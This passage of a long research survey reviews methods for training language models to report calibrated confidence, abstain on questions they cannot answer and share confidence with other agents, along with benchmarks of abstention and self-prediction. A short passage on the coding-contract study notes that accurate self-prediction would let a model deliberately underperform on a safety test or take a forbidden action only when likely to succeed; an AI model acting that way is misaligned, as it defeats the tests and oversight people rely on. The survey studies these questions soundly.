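The remedy, called RLEC, leaves out the division and gradually scales down the largest rewards during training so that high targets don't overwhelm the others. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 with RLEC increased a four-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. Changing the target barely affected models trained with TruthRL or the earlier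 method.

TruthRL also uses GRPO, but it did not collapse into constant abstention in these tests. So whether a standard method collapses seems to depend on the task, the size of the rewards and how often the model succeeds at the start.

### Where the comparisons disagree

RLCR has become the usual baseline. Arora and colleagues had RLCR abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold, and found that GracefulRL gave more correct answers and fewer errors than RLCR on mathematics. He and colleagues scored each answer as y minus the target, counted abstentions as zero, and averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. By this measure, RLCR did better with the smaller model and RLEC did better with the larger one.

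Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, criticize RLCR on other grounds. They measure the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 5%. Their method, CARE, pools the model's answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would achieve a given error rate. It then rewards the model for putting its confidence above the threshold when it is correct and below it when it is wrong. It also rewards the model for using a wide range of confidence scores.

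| New method, training data and model | Test | Measure | RLCR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Coverage at 5% error | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| CARE, HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Coverage at 5% error | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| CARE, HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Six other collections | Coverage at 5% error | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| CARE, HotpotQA, Gemma 4 E2B | Six other collections | Coverage at 5% error | 7.8% | 5.0% |
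| RLEC, mixed data, Qwen3-4B | Eight benchmarks, pooled | Average score | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| RLEC, mixed data, Qwen3-30B | Eight benchmarks, pooled | Average score | 0.236 | 0.261 |

The measure in the first row is sensitive to rounding, so it may exaggerate how far RLCR falls behind. Suppose a model gives its highest confidence, 1.0, to 60% of its answers, and 93% of those are right. No confidence threshold can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones, so the model's coverage is zero at 5% error but at least 60% at 7% error. Rodriguez and Rohrbach observed, as did He and colleagues, that RLCR models report confidence only to one decimal place.

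Rewards that score each answer separately do not favour extreme numbers over many similar questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the problem to these rewards because they push confidence towards 1 after a correct answer and towards 0 after a wrong one, but those pushes balance at q = p. The experiments by Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that rounding accounts for part of the gap. With rewards for varied numbers but no comparison between questions, coverage on mathematics was 16.3%. Adding the comparison raised it to 42.4%, so the comparison also helps.

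In each of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method against RLCR and chose a measure close to what their method optimizes. No method is best on every measure. Rewards that score confidence are clearly better than a reward for correctness alone, but the evidence for preferring one of them to another is still weak.

### How far the skill transfers

Some of the skill carries over to new subjects. Training with RLCR on HotpotQA reduced the calibration error on six unfamiliar collections from 0.40 to 0.21, though that is still seven times the trained model's error on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the AUROC on unfamiliar subjects was 0.60, so mathematics seems to be a poorer source of general self-knowledge.

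Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions on subjects such as history and medicine. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and the share of its refusals that were justified. The score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a general-purpose model of the same size. But an unanswerable question often shows signs of the problem in its wording, while a question about an obscure person may look just like one the model can answer.

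On obscure facts the results are much worse. With the larger model, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target on a checked version of SimpleQA, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall was 0.372 after ordinary training, 0.367 after RLCR and 0.368 after RLEC. A model that was right on 9% of the questions it answered, whatever the target, would have a shortfall of about 0.37. The RLEC model abstained more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than before. He and colleagues suggest that these errors come from missing knowledge, which gives confidence training little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious limitation for an agent that must decide whether to trust its memory.

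### Compared with collaborative self-play

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply.

| | Correct answers needed for | Cost of an error | Partner | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Every answer with a stated confidence | Not chosen; all thresholds count equally | None | A number |
| Three-way reward | Every answer | Chosen by the developer or stated in the prompt | None | An answer or an abstention |
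| Collaborative self-play | The team's final answer | Not chosen; only searches have a price | Helpers with different tools | ANSWER or HEDGE |

Rewarding a model directly for admitting doubt closes two gaps in collaborative self-play. When both helpers are guessing, the team's score is the same whether or not they admit it. Under RLCR, a model with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.72 on average if it claims 90% confidence, regardless of what the other models know. A three-way reward also sets a minimum accuracy for giving an answer, which the team's score does not. Direct rewards also don't depend on a listener, so the incentive can't weaken when a listener finds another way to judge the answer, as happened when Eisenstein and colleagues revealed the helpers' identities.

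Collaborative self-play may have an advantage when only the final result can be checked. Suppose several agents write a program together, and one of them reports which function it thinks contains a fault. Tests can show whether the finished program works, but there may be no record of whether the report was right. RLCR would need that record to score the report, while a team reward could still favour a report that led to a better program. The published experiments don't test this advantage, because the helpers and the asker all answer the same question and could all be scored with the same answer key.

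None of the comparisons above includes collaborative self-play, whose published results come from a different model, questions and measures. A fair test would give a lone agent the same search tools and a reward of y − (y − q)², minus the penalty for each search. Its stated confidence would then affect its score without any teammate. It would also have good reason to search. If its memory is right half the time and a search raises that to 90%, an honest agent's average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.81 before the penalty. Comparing this agent with one trained in a team, using the same model and questions, would show whether the partner adds anything that a well-designed individual reward does not.

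## Does calibrated confidence help the agents who receive it?

The calibration rewards described above compare a model's confidence with an answer key. They do not measure whether a person or another agent makes better decisions after receiving that confidence. Several research groups have tested this by training agents to send their confidence and observing what the receivers do.

### Training a speaker on a listener's reactions

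About a year before collaborative self-play, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model on how a listener responded to its answers. A speaker model answered trivia questions and expressed its confidence in each answer. A listener model then gave the probability that it would accept the answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore its prior knowledge of the subject, but it often failed to, so they also deleted the answer from the text. The listener could then judge only the phrasing, such as a claim of certainty, an authoritative tone or, for a question about a film, a story about seeing it in a cinema.

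The researchers ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. These count as equally good.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They sampled ten replies to each of 10,000 questions, compared replies to the same question, and trained the speaker to make the better reply of each pair more likely. They did not train the listener. The ranking counts a wrong answer as a success if the listener rejects it, so the speaker gains from expressing doubt even on questions that nobody can answer. The team score in collaborative self-play gives no such incentive.

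For Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, training with the listener raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance from 0.54 to 0.74, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. The speaker trained with the listener also declined to answer 25% of the test questions, up from less than 1%, although every reply in its training data contained an answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the same model with people. Five annotators played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected answers from a supposed teammate. The researchers left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

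| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

The people accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many right ones, so training on a simulated listener helped real listeners too. Some of the replies they rejected probably contained no answer, since the trained model often declined. The test was small and used a model that is now old.

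The speaker can learn any style that gets its right answers accepted, even an irritating one. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model claimed 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Tone is also a vague signal of confidence, and another agent may need to distinguish an answer that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 90% likely.

### What a receiver can do with a number

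An invented example shows how a confidence number can help. Two agents split a question in half. The first agent answers its half, and the second has one search left. The second agent can use the search to check the first answer, which makes that half right 90% of the time, and answer its own half from memory, which is right 50% of the time. Or it can trust the first answer and search for its own half, which it then gets right 90% of the time.

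Suppose the first agent gives two kinds of answers equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. If an answer is right with probability q, the team's success rate is 0.9q when the second agent trusts it and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when the second agent checks it. The second agent should therefore trust the answer only if q is above 0.5.

| What the first agent sends with its answer | What the second agent does | Team's success |
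|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always trusts | 54% |
| 0.9 or 0.3, calibrated | Trusts the first kind, checks the second | 63% |
| 0.95 or 0.7, inflated | Always trusts | 54% |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | Checks half the answers at random | 49.5% |

The inflated numbers rank the answers perfectly, but they don't help a receiver that takes them at face value. A receiver that had learned to read 0.7 as 0.3 would do as well with them as with the calibrated numbers. Receivers do worse with random numbers than with none.

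### Passing confidence along a chain

Fan and colleagues published a system of this kind, called MASCAL, in October 2026. In their main test, called sequential handoff, a planner takes a question that needs facts from several documents and picks out the first part. An upstream agent searches once and answers that part. A downstream agent receives the answer, some supporting sentences and a confidence level, and can search twice more before it answers the whole question. All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

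Each agent first answers, then writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and finally chooses between the labels "high" and "low". Its confidence comes from the scores z that the model gives to the two labels:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_high − z_low))

Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "high" gives 0.88.

Fan and colleagues reward the answer for being correct and the analysis for making the confidence accurate. The confidence reward is 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the confidence. A separate loss adjusts c directly. Because the confidence reward applies only to the analysis, it gives the agent no incentive to answer wrongly with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found this problem with the Brier score alone.

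The researchers trained the upstream agent first, froze it, and then trained the downstream agent on the upstream agent's reports, which contained real mistakes and expressions of uncertainty.

To strengthen its use of the number, they hid the upstream confidence and recalculated the probability of every word the downstream agent had written. Words whose probability changed most received more weight in training:

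weight = 1 + 0.5 × (s − average s), where s = tanh |change in log-probability|

If a word is twice as likely when the number is visible, s is 0.6. If the average s is 0.1, that word has a weight of 1.25, while a word that doesn't depend on the number has a weight of 0.95. So when the answer is right, training most strongly reinforces the steps that used the number.

Fan and colleagues tried two other arrangements. In report fusion, two upstream agents answer the same part of the question and the downstream agent receives both reports. In answer review, one agent solves the whole problem and another checks the solution. The table gives average accuracy for agents that had all trained on their tasks.

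| Arrangement | Single agent | Team without confidence | Team with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential handoff | 50.47% | 47.49% | 59.00% |
| Report fusion | 50.47% | 54.78% | 61.45% |
| Answer review, logic | 71.54% | 73.85% | 76.59% |
| Answer review, mathematics | 72.77% | 72.91% | 78.69% |

In sequential handoff, a team of agents did worse than a single agent when they didn't send their confidence, and clearly better when they did. Most of that advantage came from two collections the agents had not trained on. On the training collection, the team with confidence scored 49.31% and the single agent scored 47.26%.

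Much as the example suggests, the downstream agent also searched more when the upstream agent's confidence was low, and it revised low-confidence solutions more often in answer review.

### How much the number itself contributes

Fan and colleagues tested whether the trained team relied on the confidence value by changing only that value in the report. In sequential handoff, hiding the confidence reduced accuracy from 59.00% to 50.00%, and replacing it with random values reduced accuracy to 49.32%.

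The nine-point drop shows that the downstream agent depends on the number, but it overstates how much the number helps. An agent trained to use a signal may do badly when the signal is removed, even if it could have learned to do without it. Adding the parts of the method one at a time gives a fairer estimate.

| Training and messages | Sequential handoff | Report fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no confidence sent | 47.49% | 54.78% |
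| Calibration training added, no confidence sent | 53.28% | 56.23% |
| Confidence sent | 55.45% | 57.26% |
| Extra weight on words that depend on it | 59.00% | 61.45% |

In sequential handoff, about half of the total gain came from calibration training, before any agent sent a number. In report fusion, most of the gain came from the final step, which trains the receiver to use what it receives. Attaching a number to the report added only one or two points by itself in either arrangement.

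An unreliable confidence number can be worse than none. Hiding the confidence in the mathematics review lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.69% to 77.42%, because the reviewer could still check the solution. Replacing it with random numbers lowered accuracy to 73.07%.

Another result seems to support this conclusion but is harder to interpret. In report fusion, a team trained without the direct calibration loss scored 51.81%, while a team that sent no confidence estimates scored 54.78%. Fan and colleagues conclude that an uncalibrated signal can mislead a receiver more than no signal would. By their description, though, they removed the loss only from the downstream agent's training, so the estimates it received may still have been calibrated. In the other three tests, teams trained without this loss did better than teams that sent no confidence estimates.

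How an agent produces its confidence estimate also affects accuracy. When the agents wrote their confidence as text, accuracy in sequential handoff was only 49.97%. Calculating confidence from the scores for two labels worked much better, but a developer needs access to those scores, which another company's agent may not provide.

The confidence also remained useful in longer chains than the agents had trained on. On questions that needed four steps and three handoffs, the team with confidence answered 20.19% correctly and the team without it 17.21%. Both accuracies are low, but the Brier score for the final answers was 0.17 with confidence and 0.67 without it. An agent with 17% accuracy would score about 0.67 if it claimed 90% confidence in every answer. The team without confidence was therefore usually wrong but sounded sure, while the other team's confidence gave some warning of errors.

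### A partner gives calibration a use

Fan and colleagues also trained a single agent for both correctness and calibration, with the same data and number of searches. Its Brier score on the multi-document questions was 0.212, close to the team's 0.195 and about half that of a single agent trained only for correctness. Its accuracy was 52.97%, compared with 50.47% for the agent trained only for correctness and 59.00% for the team.

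An agent can therefore learn calibration without a partner, but a partner makes calibration useful because it can use its searches where the first agent was unsure. The single agent in this comparison stated its confidence only after answering, so that confidence could not affect the answer.

A lone agent could also try again when its confidence is low. The evidence so far suggests a small benefit. Sending the least confident fifth of the team's answers back for another round raised accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while repeating a random fifth lowered it by 0.17 points. A user can gain much more by acting on the final confidence. Among the most confident 20% of answers, 86% to 97% were correct, depending on the task.

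A direct reward can teach agents to hedge honestly without an asker, so collaborative self-play may be more useful for giving askers practice in acting on other agents' confidence. A developer who can check every helper's answer could reward each helper for calibration and reward the asker based on the team's final answer.

A calibrated number also has a clearer meaning than a label such as HEDGE. The team reward doesn't fix what HEDGE means, but outsiders can check a confidence of 0.7 by counting how often answers given that number are right. In principle, an agent from another developer could use the number without learning how the team uses its labels. Fan and colleagues did not test this, because all their agents came from the same base model.

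Training a receiver to rely on a partner makes sense only if the partner is reliable. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, where a partner's suggestions may be wrong. In one of its tasks, agents must decide which of four cards, marked U, S, 8 and 9, to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9. A partner might suggest 8, but nothing on the back of that card could break the rule.

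Their method compares the agent's response to a suggestion with its response when it is told in the prompt that the suggestion won't help. Training penalizes large differences between the two, while still rewarding success at the task. This limits the influence of a partner's message, whereas MASCAL increases it. Calibrated confidence could let an agent rely on a partner whose confidence is high and resist one whose confidence is low, unless the partner deliberately misreports its confidence.

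### Sending probabilities instead of decisions

Agents often have to combine information that none of them has in full. The simplest message an agent can send is a proposed action, but this doesn't show how close the decision was. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves that this omission can prevent agents from combining what they know, however long they talk.

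In one of their examples, two agents called Alice and Bob must choose between action 1 and action 0. The better choice depends on three random bits, each +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is right is

p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ is +1 and the agents exchange only proposed actions.

1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her. She estimates 0.70 and proposes action 1.
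2. Bob infers from this that b₁ is +1. His estimate is 0.85 if b₂ is +1 and 0.55 if it is −1. Both are above 0.5, so he proposes action 1 in either case.
3. Alice has learned nothing about b₂, so she proposes action 1 again. Further rounds would go the same way.

| b₂ | b₃ | Probability that action 1 is right | Best action | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
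| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | **0** | **1** |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The agents make the wrong decision in one of four equally likely cases. The same happens in reverse when b₁ is −1, so they are wrong a quarter of the time overall. If Bob sends his probability instead, Alice can infer b₂ from whether it is 0.85 or 0.55, calculate p exactly and choose correctly.

The error does little damage in this example because the one wrong decision is a close call. The chosen action is right 70% of the time with proposed actions and 72.5% with probabilities. The agents could also reach 72.5% with the labels from collaborative self-play. If Bob used ANSWER at 0.85 and HEDGE at 0.55, Alice could work out b₂ from the label. Two labels are enough here because Bob's estimate has only two possible values. With more bits and more rounds, an agent would have to distinguish more levels of confidence.

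The argument assumes that Bob reports his probability accurately. Suppose he is too cautious and halves its distance from 0.5, so he reports 0.85 as 0.675 and 0.55 as 0.525. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55 and takes each report to mean whichever is closer. Both reports are closer to 0.55, so she always concludes that b₂ is −1. When b₂ and b₃ are both +1, she chooses action 0, which is right only 5% of the time. Overall, her choice is right 50% of the time, compared with 70% when the agents send only actions. Excessive caution can do as much harm as excessive confidence when another agent uses the number in a calculation.

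Alice could correct the distortion by doubling each report's distance from 0.5. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction is possible whenever each distorted report corresponds to only one true probability, given the previous message. The previous message matters because an agent may be biased towards what it has just heard. A program can learn the correction from past conversations with known outcomes.

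### What language models do with probabilities

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on six-by-six mazes. Each agent sees a random half of the squares, and together they see the whole maze. They exchange messages for four rounds before every move, and a single wrong move ends the attempt. Small networks trained for the task did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and they continued to improve over the four rounds.

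Language models without such training gained much less. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, writing out a probability for each move worked about as well as naming one move, or worse. GPT-4.1-mini improved slightly. A small network trained on conversations about 100 other mazes was then used to correct the probabilities before the partner saw them. After four rounds, this at least doubled every model's success rate compared with the uncorrected probabilities.

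Part of this gain has little to do with uncertainty. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better after several rounds, so the correction probably captured more than the usual direction of travel.

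The researchers also estimated probabilities by sampling ten responses and counting how often each move appeared. This helped GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-5.4-nano, which often gave the same wrong move across samples. The method also requires ten times as many responses.

Sending more information did not help either. When each agent received its partner's full message, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it could see the whole maze.

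### Pooling information without special training

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) introduced these mazes in *The Collaboration Gap* to compare how models work alone and together. They tested 32 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model first solved complete mazes alone, then received two half-maps and had to combine them, and finally worked with a copy of itself, with each copy holding one half-map. The copies could talk freely for up to 50 turns. Scores gave partial credit, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step path would get 0.75.

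Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. The second test shows that combining two half-maps was not the whole problem, since many models could do that by themselves. Scores tended to fall the most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 with its own copy, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

Many failures began with a misunderstanding about the task. In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. They then disagreed about whether a square was blocked. The first copy could see that the square was open, but accepted that it must be a wall. Calibrated confidence would not have fixed this, because each copy could be quite sure about a different square.

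The first message made a large difference. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 set out a coordinate system and listed what it could see when it spoke first, but tended to copy its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. Davidson and colleagues found that a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without o3. Collaborative self-play avoids this problem by giving the agents a fixed format, so its training doesn't teach them to establish one.

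The study also found that the odds of conflict were about 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. Copies may understand each other better, but they may also overlook the same errors.

*MT-PingEval* extends the evidence to other kinds of private information, including photographs, chess positions and lists of people. On questions about a pair of images, when each player saw one image, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. More turns should never hurt, because the total length of the conversation was fixed and players could always spread the same messages over them. Without extended reasoning, the model improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so reasoning in private and asking questions may partly substitute for each other.

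In a game where two players look for the one person on both their lists, models improved with more turns, but mostly because they had more chances to guess. With sixteen turns, a simple program that proposed people at random did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning.

The models' habit of agreeing with each other, noted earlier, was mainly a matter of style. In the chess game, where players work out which of two positions came first, the Gemini models were far more likely to accept a partner's correct proposal than an incorrect one. Stopping too early was a more serious problem in the image-guessing games. In the game with photographs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average, despite instructions not to finish until it was completely sure. Well-calibrated confidence would give a player a better basis for deciding whether to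 ask another question.

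## How honest are current models about their limits?

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models. Larger commercial models might already report their limits well enough without such training. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The best models have become much more willing to decline factual questions they can't answer, but the coding agents in published tests badly overestimated their chances of success. Giving one small model a search tool made it more confident in its wrong answers.

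### Acting on internal confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, reported early signs of self-knowledge. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted. They could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was right. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions were good on familiar tasks but poorly calibrated on new ones.

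Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer or decline. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability the model assigned to its choice. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigned far too much probability to its choices, so they corrected the figures using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again with declining as a fifth option.

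GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second round. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how closely it matched available source texts. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model whose activations they could edit. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The researchers averaged them separately over 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The model abstained on 28.2% of new questions without any change, 7.0% when the researchers added this difference to its activations, and 66.5% when they subtracted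 it.

This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention. But Kumaran and colleagues chose the confident questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the edit may have acted on the tendency to decline as well as on confidence in the answer.

Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy surprisingly little. The model was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could decline, it answered 43.4% of them and was right on 69.1% of those. Declining removed 53% of its right answers and 63% of its errors, while declining the same number of questions at random would have removed about 57% of each. Its corrected probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so a program that declined the least confident answers would have done much better. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might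 have no right option, although all of them had one.

Gemma had a different weakness. The confidence it acted on was a poor indicator of whether it was right, with an AUROC of only 0.62. When the edit made Gemma answer 93% of questions instead of 33.5%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Users can't reliably fix this by telling the model how confident it must be to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o such thresholds, it was too cautious. With a threshold of only 46%, it still declined to answer half the time when it was 80% confident. For most thresholds, Gemma almost never declined until the researchers reworded the instruction.

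The models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with their probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was a poorer guide than those probabilities to which answers were right. But for all four models in the study, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. A model's statement that it is unsure therefore reflects something that affects its behaviour, even if it is an inaccurate guide to whether the model is right.

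### Declining to answer

Some questions have no good answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or ask about something nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train reasoning models on most directly.

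*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers. In Şenol and colleagues' terms, this would be monitoring without control.

An agent will more often face questions that have an answer it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of such questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

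When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 44 on the same version of the test. This rapid progress combines greater knowledge with greater willingness to decline, which don't always rise together. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have got 37% of the questions wrong.

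Artificial Analysis updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Two of the leading models on it are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
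| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or only partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Accuracy, counting only right and wrong answers | about 76% | about 93% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. For Claude, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, or 68 − 46 = 22%. For Gemini, the calculation uses the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. If Gemini was right on a% of the questions and wrong on w%, then a − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − a), which gives a ≈ 58.6 and w ≈ 4.6.

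Claude has the higher accuracy, but Gemini has a much lower error rate. A model can achieve a low error rate by declining nearly every question. In an earlier ranking, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything. An abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the model would have answered the declined questions correctly.

With all three shares, a user can account for how much harm an error does in their own work. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini is the better choice. If the harm is less than about half the good, Claude is better.

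The table still can't show which model knows more. If Gemini had guessed on the questions in the third row and got a quarter of them right, it would have matched Claude's accuracy. The two models may know about the same amount and differ mainly in how readily they guess.

Developers now have a commercial reason to care about this difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model intelligence, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. The index therefore rewards abstention to some extent, unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized. Out of these 15 points, Gemini would earn about 10.3 and Claude about 8.4.

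### Predicting success before starting

An agent about to spend an hour on a task needs to estimate whether it can finish. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were comparatively unreliable at rating their own ability from a description of the task. The probabilities they gave for individual cases were more useful. These were poorly calibrated, but on many tasks the more extreme ones were also more accurate, which helps a user decide which answers to discard.

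*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Successive Claude models improved, but newer and larger Llama and GPT models did no better than older ones.

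In a second experiment, the researchers penalized overconfidence. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar if it succeeded, lost a dollar if it failed and got nothing if it declined. They chose the tasks so that half were within the model's ability. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted before it considered the next.

A model that accepts every contract can expect to break even. If it accepts only half, and 70% of those are tasks it can do, it earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = $0.20 per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made money this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, although it hadn't become better at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

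Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities. The losses came from inaccurate estimates, so better estimates should lead fairly directly to better decisions. But the researchers warn that a model would also need accurate self-prediction to score deliberately low on a safety test, or to take a forbidden action only when it was likely to succeed. Overconfidence currently makes such behaviour easier to detect.

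Step-by-step reasoning had to be off in these two experiments, because the tasks were short enough for a model to solve in its reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. Longer tasks avoid this problem.

### Predicting success along the way

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems that require many steps. After every tool call, they asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered information about each problem, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

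Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test with stronger models on 100 harder software problems. One copy of a model wrote the code. A separate copy, which could read files but not run the code, estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the work and after it was finished.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
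|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Claude's estimates fell during the work, averaging 17% late in the task, then jumped to an average of 61% for the same set of problems once the work was complete. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this pattern, because the model was prompted to look for signs of confusion during the work but only to review a proposed fix at the end. The wording may also be why confidence fell here but rose in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, where the agent doing the work made its own estimates.

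The falling estimates were weak predictors of failure. Confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks the agents solved and tasks they failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on solved tasks. Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates were no better than chance a quarter of the way through but reached an AUROC of 0.64 by halfway.

Seeing the finished work didn't help either. In all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but one case shows how they might arise. Before adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a plausible-looking patch that in fact failed, it raised the estimate to 82%.

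Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. On a library-catalogue task, a one-line patch also failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%.

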